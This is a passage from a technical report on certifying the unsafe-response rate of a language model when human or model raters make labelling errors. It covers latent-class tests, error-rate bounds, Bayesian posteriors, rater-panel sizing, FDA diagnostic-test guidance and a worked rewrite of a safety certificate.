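More careful review doesn't always resolve disagreement. In dermatology, examining tissue under a microscope is the standard way to confirm a diagnosis, but *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that this produces only moderate agreement. The choice of reviewer can also change an estimate more than sampling error does. In Koomullil's study of grants to American universities, switching between three human readers moved the estimated value of research grants by $3.93 billion,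 2.7 times the sampling interval.

The certificate is therefore a claim, with an approximate error risk of ζ, that the stated adjudicators, following the stated rules, would label less than a share α of the model's responses unsafe.

### Testing the failure rate in a hidden-label model

If nobody can adjudicate, the evaluator can fit a hidden-label model to the raters' labels and test the failure rate θ within it. The raters' error rates are also unknown, so the evaluator can use a profile likelihood. For each value of θ, the evaluator finds the raters' true and false positive rates that make the observed labels most probable, and records that probability.

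The test compares two fits. One leaves θ free, and the other forces it to be at or above the threshold. The test statistic is

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the free fit − log-likelihood of the restricted fit)

A large Λ means that no failure rate at or above the threshold fits the labels well. If ζ is 5%, the evaluator certifies the model when the free estimate is below α and Λ exceeds 2.71. This cutoff comes from the chi-squared distribution that Λ follows in large samples when θ equals the threshold.

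Suppose three raters with the same error rates label 1,000 responses. Ten responses get three flags, 15 get two, 135 get one and 840 get none. When the failure rate is free to vary, the best fit reproduces these counts exactly, with a failure rate of 2.0%, a TPR of 0.79 and an FPR of 0.050. When the failure rate is fixed at 5%, the best fit has a TPR of about 0.53 and an FPR of about 0.043, and it predicts about 25 responses with two flags instead of 15. Λ is about 5.5, so the evaluator certifies the language model.

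The number of responses needed depends heavily on how accurate the raters are. For a model with a failure rate of 2%, three independent raters with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 would need to label about 2.5 times as many responses as would be needed with correct labels to reach the same precision. If their TPR were 0.6 and their FPR 0.1, the multiple would be about 36, and the standard error with 1,000 responses would be 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate.

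In such cases the data barely identify the failure rate, and the cutoff of 2.71 becomes unreliable. The cutoff is also unreliable when the best fit has an error rate of exactly zero, which is common when there are few failures. In either case, the evaluator can simulate many datasets from the restricted fit and choose a cutoff that the test statistic exceeds in at most 5% of them. This is usually more accurate, but it still relies on estimated error rates.

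When the data don't identify the failure rate at all, the profile likelihood is flat. In the earlier example, two raters each flagged 10% of responses, with 5% flagged by both, and every failure rate from 4.7% to 20% fitted the data perfectly. At a threshold of 5%, the restricted fit is as good as the unrestricted one, so Λ is zero and the evaluator correctly withholds the certificate.

A wrong statistical model is more dangerous because its likelihood can peak sharply at the wrong value. In another earlier example, three raters tended to miss the same subtle failures. The statistical model matched the observed label patterns exactly but estimated a failure rate of 5.1% when the true rate was 10%. The test would therefore behave as if the language model really failed 5.1% of the time. With a threshold of 8% and 1,000 responses, it would wrongly certify the language model more than nine times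 in ten.

If the raters' errors follow the stated pattern, then the failure rate is below α, with an error risk of about ζ in large samples. That risk does not include the chance that the errors follow a different pattern.

### Surrogate Representation Inference

A hidden-label model ignores the text of the responses. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) presents a method, SRI, that also uses the text and needs only two fallible human labels per item. SRI is for social scientists who want to compare a property of texts between groups, such as how Democrats and Republicans talk about immigration. An evaluator could use it to compare responses to ordinary and adversarial prompts, and combine the two failure rates into an overall rate.

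SRI first estimates each rater's error rates from how often the two raters agree within each group. This works only if the groups have different failure rates, as in the Hui–Walter design for two raters and two sets of prompts. SRI then corrects each rater's label as Egami and Shin do, with (label − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), and multiplies the two corrected labels to score each response.

If both raters have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a response scores 1.60 when both flag it, −0.08 when only one does, and 0.004 when neither does. These scores average 1 over unsafe responses and 0 over safe ones if the raters' errors are independent. A neural network learns to predict the scores from the text, so the many responses without human labels can also improve the estimate.

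The assumptions are strict. Each rater must be right more than half the time about both safe and unsafe responses. The two raters' errors must be independent, and a response's text may affect its ratings only through its true label. A rater must therefore be equally likely to miss any unsafe response, whether it is an open threat or a refusal with harmful instructions in its last paragraph. Nakamura says that when these assumptions fail, it is usually because vague coding rules leave raters to fill the gaps with their own reasoning.

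A condition on agreement between raters also cannot be met as printed. It requires the probability that both raters give a particular label to an item from a particular group to exceed 0.5, for every label and every group. These events are mutually exclusive, so at most one can have a probability above 0.5. Nakamura probably intended a weaker condition, but an evaluator could not use this one as a check.

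To test the independence assumptions, Nakamura suggests that researchers label a small set of texts themselves, perhaps 100, and treat those labels as correct. Among texts with the same true label, they then check whether the raters' labels look unrelated to each other and to the text. This doesn't work well on a random sample because failures are too rare. If a model fails 3% of the time, 100 random responses would include about three failures, far too few to show whether raters miss the same ones.

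In simulations, SRI reduced standard errors by more than half when an automated classifier was moderately accurate, and had less bias than existing methods when human labels contained errors. The main application used 248,616 segments of congressional speeches, of which people had labelled 3,643. SRI reduced standard errors by about a third in that application, but the analysis treated the human labels as correct. An evaluator would need the version that allows for errors in human labels, and the evidence for that version comes from the simulations.

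### Bounding the failure rate

An evaluator may not know the raters' error rates but still be confident that they lie within certain limits. These limits give a range for the failure rate. Solving the observed-rate formula for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

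Suppose raters flag 4% of responses, their TPR is between 0.8 and 1, and their FPR is between 0 and 0.03. A higher value of either rate means a lower failure rate, because the raters then either missed fewer failures or raised more false alarms. The two extremes are therefore

- highest: (0.04 − 0)/(0.8 − 0) = 5.0%
- lowest: (0.04 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03) = 1.0%

Labelling more responses would pin down the 4% but would not narrow the range from 1% to 5%. Only better information about the raters can do that:

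| TPR | FPR | Range for θ when raters flag 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.03 | 1.0% to 5.0% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.03 | 1.0% to 4.4% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1.0% to 3.8% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.03 | 1.0% to 8.0% |

Showing that raters wrongly flag at least 1% of safe responses lowers the upper end more than raising the minimum TPR from 0.8 to 0.9 does. An evaluator who knows nothing about false alarms can always safely set the minimum FPR to zero, though this makes a good model harder to certify.

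The evaluator should certify the model only if the whole range, widened for sampling error, lies below α. If the 4% came from 40 flags in 1,000 responses, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit on the observed rate is 5.2%. Dividing by 0.8 gives an upper limit of 6.5% for the failure rate, so the model would fail certification at a 5% threshold.

The same rule can be written as an exact test. Among all models that should fail, the lowest possible observed rate is

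α′ = FPR_min + (TPR_min − FPR_min)·α

This shifted threshold is the one Feng and colleagues use for an LLM judge, except that it uses minimum values of the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) instead of estimates. With a minimum TPR of 0.8 and a minimum FPR of 0, a 5% threshold on the true rate becomes a 4% threshold on the flagged rate. The exact binomial test then permits 29 flags in 1,000 responses instead of 38. The test keeps the chance of false certification at or below 5% whenever the actual TPR and FPR are at or above their minimums, and it doesn't assume that raters err independently.

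### Where the limits on error rates come from

The result of this test depends mostly on the minimum TPR, which is hard to establish. The evaluator needs a representative sample of failures, including those that the raters missed. If 3% of responses are failures, adjudicators would have to review about 3,300 random responses to find 100 failures. The evaluator could then test the failure rate directly on the adjudicated labels, without the raters.

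A cheaper method is to plant known failures among the responses. Suppose raters catch 90 of 100 planted failures. The one-sided 97.5% lower limit on their TPR is then 82.4%, and the shifted threshold is 4.1%. To keep the total error risk at 5%, the evaluator allots 2.5% to the TPR limit and runs the binomial test at the remaining 2.5%. The model passes if raters flag at most 28 of 1,000 responses.

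The calculation holds only if raters catch the model's own failures at least as often as the planted ones. If the planted failures are more obvious and raters catch only half of the real ones, they would flag only 2.5% of the responses from a model with a 5% failure rate, assuming no false alarms. That model would pass about three times in four. Using a TPR measured on a different model carries the same risk.

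The resulting claim must include the condition that raters catch at least 80% of this model's unsafe responses. If they do, the model's failure rate is below α, with an error risk of at most ζ.

### Bounds when the rule itself is ambiguous

The range for θ can also reflect uncertainty about what the rule means. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies a language model that labels data according to written instructions, when the instructions have more than one reading and the labels do not reveal which is right. Its certificates are lower limits on error rather than upper limits on a failure rate.

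The method uses the labelling model's own probabilities. A label is admissible for an input if the model gives it at least a chosen probability, such as 20%. Let D be the share of inputs with two or more admissible labels. Two labellings can use only admissible labels and still differ on all of those inputs, where any single answer disagrees with at least one of the two. The error rates against the two labellings therefore add up to at least D, so one of them must be at least D/2. Collecting more labels from the same source can't reduce this bound, because the labels would be the same whichever labelling was right.

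An auditor can estimate D from N inputs without knowing any correct labels. With confidence 1 − δ, the certified minimum for the worst-case error is

½ × (observed share − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))

or zero if this is negative. Anahtarci applied the method to Qwen 2.5–3B, a small open model, with 100 inputs and 90% confidence. Under one content-moderation prompt, 29% of inputs had two admissible labels. The margin for sampling error was 12.2 percentage points, which left a certified minimum of 8.4%.

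A paraphrase of the prompt gave a minimum of zero, and so did two control tasks with exact rules. Zero was expected for the controls, but under the paraphrase it came from the model putting nearly all its probability on one label. Anahtarci stresses that a zero is not evidence of safety or of a clear rule. The 8.4% doesn't measure human disagreement either. When Anahtarci wrote out two possible readings of the moderation rule, the labels from those readings did not match the admissible labels closely enough for the result to carry over.

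These sets of labels could be used to bound a failure rate, although Anahtarci doesn't propose this. The evaluator could count a response as a failure whenever "unsafe" is admissible and run the exact binomial test on that count. If the model passed, its failure rate would be below the threshold under every admissible reading. If the labelling model's probabilities determined which labels were admissible, the certificate would hold only for the readings that model identifies, and the paraphrase shows how easily it can miss one. Human response sets, which record every label a rater considers reasonable, would be a better basis.

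### The posterior probability that a model is safe

A Bayesian evaluator weights the possible error rates by how plausible they are, instead of treating all rates within the bounds alike. The evaluator chooses prior distributions for θ and for the raters' TPR and FPR, then updates them with the observed labels. The evaluator might certify the model if the posterior probability that θ is below the threshold α is at least 95%.

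When the raters' error rates are uncertain, the answer can depend on the priors no matter how many labels there are. Suppose raters flag 4% of a practically unlimited number of responses. The table shows the posterior probability that the failure rate θ is below 5%, using uniform priors for θ and for the raters' error rates within the stated ranges.

| Prior for TPR | Prior for FPR | Probability that θ is below 5% |
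|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.03 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.03 | 81% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 51% |

In the top row, a failure rate of 5% would require the lowest TPR and the lowest FPR at once. The prior gives almost no weight to that combination, so the Bayesian evaluator would certify the model, while the test based on bounds would not. In the bottom row, the evaluator trusts the raters not to raise false alarms, so more of the flags must be real and the model looks worse.

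None of these priors can be checked against the flags alone, because every combination of error rates in the table fits a 4% flag rate exactly. A developer who could pick the priors after seeing the labels could often choose the result. The evaluator should fix the priors beforehand, preferably from adjudicated data, and report how the probability changes under other priors.

### Why 95% probability is not 5% false certification

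Controlling false certification limits the probability that an unsafe model is certified. The posterior probability that a model is unsafe given its results also depends on how common unsafe models are. These two probabilities can differ greatly even when every label is correct.

Suppose 90% of models have a failure rate of 1%, and the other 10% have a failure rate of 5%, which is the threshold. After 19 safe responses in a row, the posterior probability that a model has the 1% failure rate is just over 95%, so the evaluator certifies it. But a model at the threshold produces 19 safe responses in a row 38% of the time. The exact binomial test requires 59 safe responses in a row to keep that chance below 5%.

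If the prior is right, only 4.8% of certified models will be unsafe, which may be what a regulator cares about most. If half of all models are at the threshold instead, 31% of the certificates issued under the same rule will be false. A developer's record with earlier models could justify the favourable prior, but that record is weakest as evidence when the new model is very different from them.

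An evaluator can combine the approaches by simulating the Bayesian rule. They set the failure rate to α, try many values for the raters' error rates, and record how often the rule certifies the model at each. They then raise the required probability until the highest certification rate is at most ζ. This restores control of false certification over the values tried, but removes much of the advantage of a favourable prior.

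### Carrying label uncertainty into the score

*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use uncertain labels without reducing each to a single answer. It evaluates systems that identify skin conditions from images, using reference data from dermatologists who listed several possible diagnoses and often disagreed. The usual procedure merges these lists into one answer and scores the system against it.

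Stutz and colleagues use a statistical model to infer the plausible diagnoses for each image and the probability of each. They evaluate a system across these diagnoses to get uncertainty-adjusted versions of measures such as top-k accuracy, the share of images for which the correct condition is among the system's first k guesses. They found that the right answer was significantly uncertain for most images and that standard evaluation could overestimate performance by several percentage points.

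For a safety evaluation, the corresponding procedure would be to draw a plausible set of true labels for all responses, calculate the failure rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws with a failure rate below α approximates the posterior probability that the model's failure rate is below α, provided the draws also account for the random selection of prompts.

Each draw must also start with new values for the raters' error rates. Suppose a model gives 900 responses a 1% probability of being unsafe and 100 responses a 30% probability. If the evaluator draws the labels independently with these probabilities fixed, the failure rate averages 3.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.55 percentage points. But if the raters miss more failures than the model assumes, many of the probabilities are too low at once, and independent draws don't account for this shared error.

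In Stutz and colleagues' model, the analyst chooses a setting for how reliable the annotators are. The score therefore reflects uncertainty about the labels, but the method, like any Bayesian certificate, needs outside information about how far to trust the annotators.

### Choosing a route

| Route | What the evaluator adds | Main assumption | Control of false certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adjudication | Careful reviews with known selection probabilities | The adjudicators' verdict is the right label | Approximate with PA-DSL, exact with a simple random sample |
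| Hidden-label model | Several labels per response | Raters' errors follow the model | Approximate, and lost if the model is wrong |
| Bounds | Minimum values for TPR and FPR | The minimums hold for this model's responses | Exact if the minimums are certain |
| Posterior probability | Priors for the failure rate and rater errors | The priors are reasonable | None, unless the evaluator calibrates the rule |

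Adjudicating randomly selected responses is the best basis for a certificate when the evaluator can afford it, because the evaluator controls the selection. The other methods require assumptions about how people make mistakes. For very strict thresholds, adjudication may cost too much, and the evaluator may have to rely on bounds or a model for part of the argument.

A small number of reviews can still show that a model of the raters is wrong. In the example of the subtle failures, about 4% of the responses passed by all three raters are unsafe, but the fitted hidden-label model implies that almost none are. If adjudicators reviewed a random 100 of these responses, they would find at least one failure 98% of the time, and the evaluator would then know not to trust the estimate of 5.1%.

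## How many raters a certificate needs and what it may claim

Suppose five raters label the same 1,000 responses and flag 3% of them on average. The evaluator then has 5,000 labels, but from only five people. The labels are good evidence that these five would flag less than 5% of the model's responses. They are much weaker evidence that people in general would, because another five might be stricter.

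To keep the arithmetic simple, let the failure rate be the mean share, the average share of a population that would flag a response.

### Three sources of variation

Let X be 1 if rater j flags response i and 0 otherwise. It can be split into four parts:

Xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean share, aᵢ is how much more often people flag this response than the average response, and bⱼ is how much more often this rater flags responses than the average rater. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, includes slips and effects such as one rater's objection to a particular joke.

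If the evaluator draws N responses and K raters at random, and every rater labels every response, the variance of the average flag rate is

σₐ²/N + σ_b²/K + σₑ²/(NK)

The rater part of the variance is divided only by K, the number of raters, so labelling more responses does not reduce it. Suppose raters' flag rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With five raters, the standard error is then at least 4/√5, or 1.8 points, even with unlimited responses. When the threshold and ζ are both 5%, the model passes under the normal approximation only if its average flag rate is below 5% − 1.645 × 1.8%, or about 2%. This limit rises to 3.5% with 20 raters and 4.3% with 100.

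A claim about only the five raters omits the rater part of the variance. For example, if σₐ² is 0.02, σₑ² is 0.026 and there are 1,000 responses, the average flag rate can be at most 4.2% for a claim about the five raters and 1.9% for a claim about the rater population. A rate of 3% therefore supports only the claim about the five raters.

A common mistake is to treat all 5,000 labels as independent, which would put the limit at 4.5%. With that limit, the model would pass about 39% of the time if the population's mean share were exactly 5%.

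*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of how well models write code. Pooling 495 runs, five per problem, gave a confidence interval of the wrong width. For a claim about coding problems in general, the correct interval was typically about twice as wide as the pooled one, and for a claim about only the problems in the test, it was about half as wide.

STABLEVAL, Bonagiri and colleagues' hidden-label method for ranking systems, resamples the responses but not the annotators, so its intervals also apply only to the annotators hired.

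An evaluator can estimate the three variances from a pilot in which several raters label the same responses, provided the data record who gave each label. The smaller DICES set from Aroyo and colleagues, in which every rater labelled every conversation, is a public example. *Skewed Score* (2025) similarly separates two effects in automated graders, with one term for each grader's general tendency and another for how its scores depart from that tendency on a particular item. If each rater labels each response only once, the evaluator can't distinguish a rater's reaction to a particular response from a slip, so σₑ² includes both.

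### Why five raters are too few for the normal approximation

The limit of about 2% applies only if the evaluator already knows that the standard deviation is 0.04. An evaluator who estimates it from the same five raters should replace 1.645 with 2.13, the value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the estimate is also 0.04, the limit falls to 1.2%.

Even this correction assumes that personal flag rates roughly follow a normal distribution, which is unlikely when most people flag very little. Suppose 90% of a population each flag 3.7% of responses and the other 10% each flag 17%. The mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 0.04, as before. Five randomly chosen raters will include nobody from the strict group 59% of the time. All five then flag 3.7%, the estimated rater variance is close to zero, and with enough responses the evaluator certifies a model exactly at the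 threshold.

A panel needs 29 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one from the strict group. No formula applied to the labels of five similar raters can show that a stricter group exists.

### How to spend a fixed number of labels

The next table divides 5,000 labels in different ways, using the same three variances.

| Who labels what | Standard error (percentage points) | Average flag rate must be below |
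|---|---|---|
| 5 raters label the same 1,000 responses | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 20 raters label the same 250 responses | 1.3 | 2.9% |
| 100 raters label the same 50 responses | 2.1 | 1.6% |
| 200 raters label 25 different responses each | 0.4 | 4.3% |
| 5,000 raters label one different response each | 0.3 | 4.5% |

If every rater must label every response, the best number of raters for a budget of B labels is √(B·σ_b²/σₐ²), which is 20 here. But the evaluator does much better by assigning each response to only one rater, because when estimating a mean share, a second label on the same response adds less information than a label on a new one.

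Much of the research on labelling budgets seems to recommend the opposite, because it is mostly about whether a test can detect that one model matches human labels better than another.

In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for this problem. Each simulated test had 1,000 items with five human responses each, and the researchers knew the correct p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. They compared six ways of estimating the p-value from a single test. When the models differed slightly, resampling the items and keeping all five responses gave an estimate within 0.002 of the correct value with the best performance measure. When only the first response to each item was used, the estimate was off by at least 0.06, more than the usual 0.05 significance level.

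In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to existing datasets. They found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that a fixed budget was sometimes best used by collecting as many as 100 per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this to yes-or-no and other categorical labels. They fitted simulations to five sets of human labels and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item. They compared two simulated models, one that followed the human distribution of labels exactly and one with added noise. For simulations based on DICES, the table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference between the models at one noise level, and the split between items and labels per item that gave the lowest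 p-value.

| How the models were scored | Labels needed | Labels per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common label | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Number of conversations on which each model was closer to people | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Average distance from the full distribution of labels | 500 | 80 | about 6 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this research, says that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item, and that adding items helps more than adding raters when the goal is to match the majority vote. The bottom row of the table shows why this advice does not apply to certificates. Six conversations can be enough to compare two models when the noise affects every conversation, but showing that a model fails less than 5% of the time takes at least 59 responses, even if all the labels are correct and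 there are no failures.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also favoured more items over more ratings per item. Studies with one rating on each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents. The data had only three ratings per item, too few to test the large panels that the other studies recommend.

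The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* drew new, anonymous raters for every item, but in practice a strict rater is strict on many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling whole raters from the DICES data. With 5,000 labels, the lowest p-value for agreement with the most common label rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When the simulated models were closer together, 25,000 labels were enough if the researchers ignored who gave each label, but even 50,000 were too few if they kept track of the raters.

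Pandita and colleagues found a similar effect in a toxicity dataset in which the same people labelled batches of 20 comments. Keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed for the same measure from 500 to 2,500. These results come from redrawing the same limited pools of raters, which they acknowledge is a poor substitute for recruiting more. The results don't establish how many raters a certificate needs, but they show that evaluators should record who gave each label.

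### How many raters each response needs when there is a cutoff

An evaluator who defines failure by a cutoff needs several labels per response. The majority of a small panel doesn't match the population's majority very well. In the earlier example of 100 responses, 6% were failures because most of the population would flag them. On average, the majority of a random panel would flag 5.4% with five raters, 5.5% with 25, and 5.9% with 101. Most of the shortfall comes from responses that 60% of people would flag, since a random panel can easily have a majority that wouldn't flag them.

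A better approach is to count a response as a possible failure if at least three of nine randomly chosen raters flag it. A response that at least half of the population would flag has at least a 91% chance of getting three or more flags, so a model with a 5% failure rate would have at least 4.55% of its responses counted. This is the test based on bounds from the previous section, with the minimum true positive rate derived from the random sampling of raters.

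With 200 responses and a 4.55% threshold, the exact binomial test lets a model pass with up to four counted responses, and the chance of false certification is at most 4.8%. The test is cautious because some harmless responses will also get three flags. A model would still pass about 89% of the time if 1% of its responses were failures that nearly everyone flags and another 1% were responses that a fifth of people would flag.

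The binomial calculation requires new raters for every response, or 1,800 people in total. If people label several responses each, a few unusually lenient raters can affect many verdicts. The evaluator then has to account for differences between raters, for example by resampling raters as well as responses, and the error limit becomes approximate.

### A precedent from medical testing

Medical regulators have also had to decide what developers may claim when nobody knows the right answers. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers medical tests with a positive or negative result. It distinguishes comparing a new test with a reference standard (the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition) from comparing it with anything else.

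A developer can report sensitivity (the true positive rate, or TPR) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate, or FPR) only when comparing against a reference standard. The FDA says that without one, these are "not appropriate terms to describe the comparative results". Developers should do the same calculations but call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement.

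In the guidance's worked example, a new test is positive for 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition according to a reference standard, so its sensitivity is 86.3%. If those 51 had only tested positive on another imperfect test, 86.3% would be the new test's positive percent agreement with that test. The percentage would also depend on which test was the basis for comparison. The new test is positive for 45 patients in all, and the other test would agree on 44 of them, or 97.8%.

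The guidance recommends different approaches depending on what is available:

- If a reference standard exists but is impractical to use on everyone, the developer can apply it to a suitable subset and correct the estimates for the selection.
- If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, ideally before anyone collects specimens and always independently of the new test's results.
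- If that is impossible, the developer should report agreement, with the full table of results and confidence intervals.

In safety evaluation, an LLM judge is most like the new medical test. Evaluators often report its TPR against ordinary raters' labels, but by FDA's reasoning this figure is positive percent agreement. The distinction matters because rater mistakes can make a perfect judge appear to have a TPR of 0.67, as in the earlier example. A panel following a stated protocol could serve as a constructed reference standard. If it is impractical for the panel to review every item, having it review a random subset follows FDA's advice.

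The guidance does not cover the failure rate itself, but the same principle can apply. If nobody has adjudicated any responses or otherwise established how accurate the raters are, the evaluator can certify how often raters flag the model's responses. To call this the failure rate, the evaluator would have to either define failure by the raters' opinions or make an assumption about their errors.

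Several other recommendations in the guidance are also useful for certificates. FDA warns that different hidden-label models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates, and it recommends reporting results under a range of models and assumptions. It rejects reviewing only the cases where two tests disagree, because both can be wrong when they agree. It also advises against discarding unclear results. One option is to report the figures twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. In the smaller DICES set, where 33% of verdicts were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", this would give an unsafe share of 33% to 39%.

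### How labelling errors affect a published grade

AILuminate, a prominent benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades the safety of AI systems using numerical thresholds. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, an ensemble of language models labels the responses. A system gets the top grade, "Excellent", if less than 0.1% of its responses violate the benchmark's standard. The other grades depend on how its violation rate compares with a reference system's: "Very Good" is less than half the reference rate, "Good" is 0.5 to 1.5 times, "Fair" is 1.5 to 3 times, and "Poor" is more than three times.

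If the labelling models wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a system that never failed would be right at the top threshold of 0.1%. Even with perfect labels, sampling error can produce the wrong grade. On a test of 12,000 prompts, a system with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1% would have fewer than 12 violations about 46% of the time, and would then be rated "Excellent" if the grade depended only on the observed rate. To keep the chance of certifying such a system below 5%, a certificate could allow at most six violations.

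In a comparison with a reference system, missed failures don't affect the ratio of the two measured failure rates if the labelling models miss the same share for both systems and raise no false alarms. False alarms pull the ratio towards 1 because they add roughly the same amount to both rates. The table assumes that the labelling models have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 1%, and that the reference system has a true failure rate of 2%. These error rates are illustrative, not measurements of AILuminate's labels.

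| True failure rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4, Very Good | 0.62, Good |
| 7% | 3.5, Poor | 2.6, Fair |

Both systems look more average than they are. The safer one loses a grade and the less safe one gains a grade.

A relative grade also depends on how the reference system performs. Readers can't tell whether "Very Good" means a failure rate below a fixed threshold unless they know the reference system's true failure rate.

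### Rewriting a weak certificate

Suppose a developer publishes this certificate:

> Independent testing shows with 95% confidence that Model X is at least 95% safe.

It doesn't specify who decided what was safe, which prompts the evaluator used or what the 95% confidence covers. If the evaluator had used the design with nine raters per response, the certificate could instead read:

> We tested version 2.1 of Model X, with default settings, on 200 prompts drawn at random from the English prompts that US users sent it in August 2026. A response is a failure if at least half of US adults would label it unsafe after reading the whole conversation and version 3 of our rules. We certify that less than 5% of the model's responses to such prompts are failures. If the true rate were 5% or more, our procedure would have at most a 5% chance of issuing this certificate. Nine people labelled each response,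 and nobody labelled more than one response. Three responses received at least three "unsafe" labels, and the test allowed up to four such responses. The result assumes that the raters were a random sample of US adults and labelled independently. We did not correct for careless labels or check the raters' judgements against outside facts.

The new version states the definition of failure, the distribution of prompts, the population of raters, the cutoff (one half) and ζ (5%). Readers can also see what the certificate leaves out, such as prompts in Spanish or dangerous advice that most adults would fail to recognise.

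Random sampling is the hardest assumption to satisfy. If the raters were paid labellers from a particular website, the certificate should name that website's labellers as the population instead of US adults. A claim about all US adults would require evidence that the two groups label responses alike, or a correction for how they differ.

The assumption about labeling errors can also change the test. The test as written classifies a response by the labels people would actually give, including careless ones. Suppose the evaluator instead defined failure by the labels people would give after reading carefully, and believed that up to 5% of the people who should flag a response under that definition pass it by mistake. For a response at the cutoff, the chance of at least three flags would fall from 91% to 88%, and the test would allow three counted responses instead of four. Model X would still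 pass, but the certificate would have to state the 5% assumption and the evidence for it.

If the evaluator had hired only five people to label everything, the certificate would have to define failure by those five people's labels, for example as a response that at least three of them would label unsafe. The exact binomial test would then apply to their majority verdicts, with no allowance for differences between raters, but the certificate would not cover what anyone else would consider unsafe.
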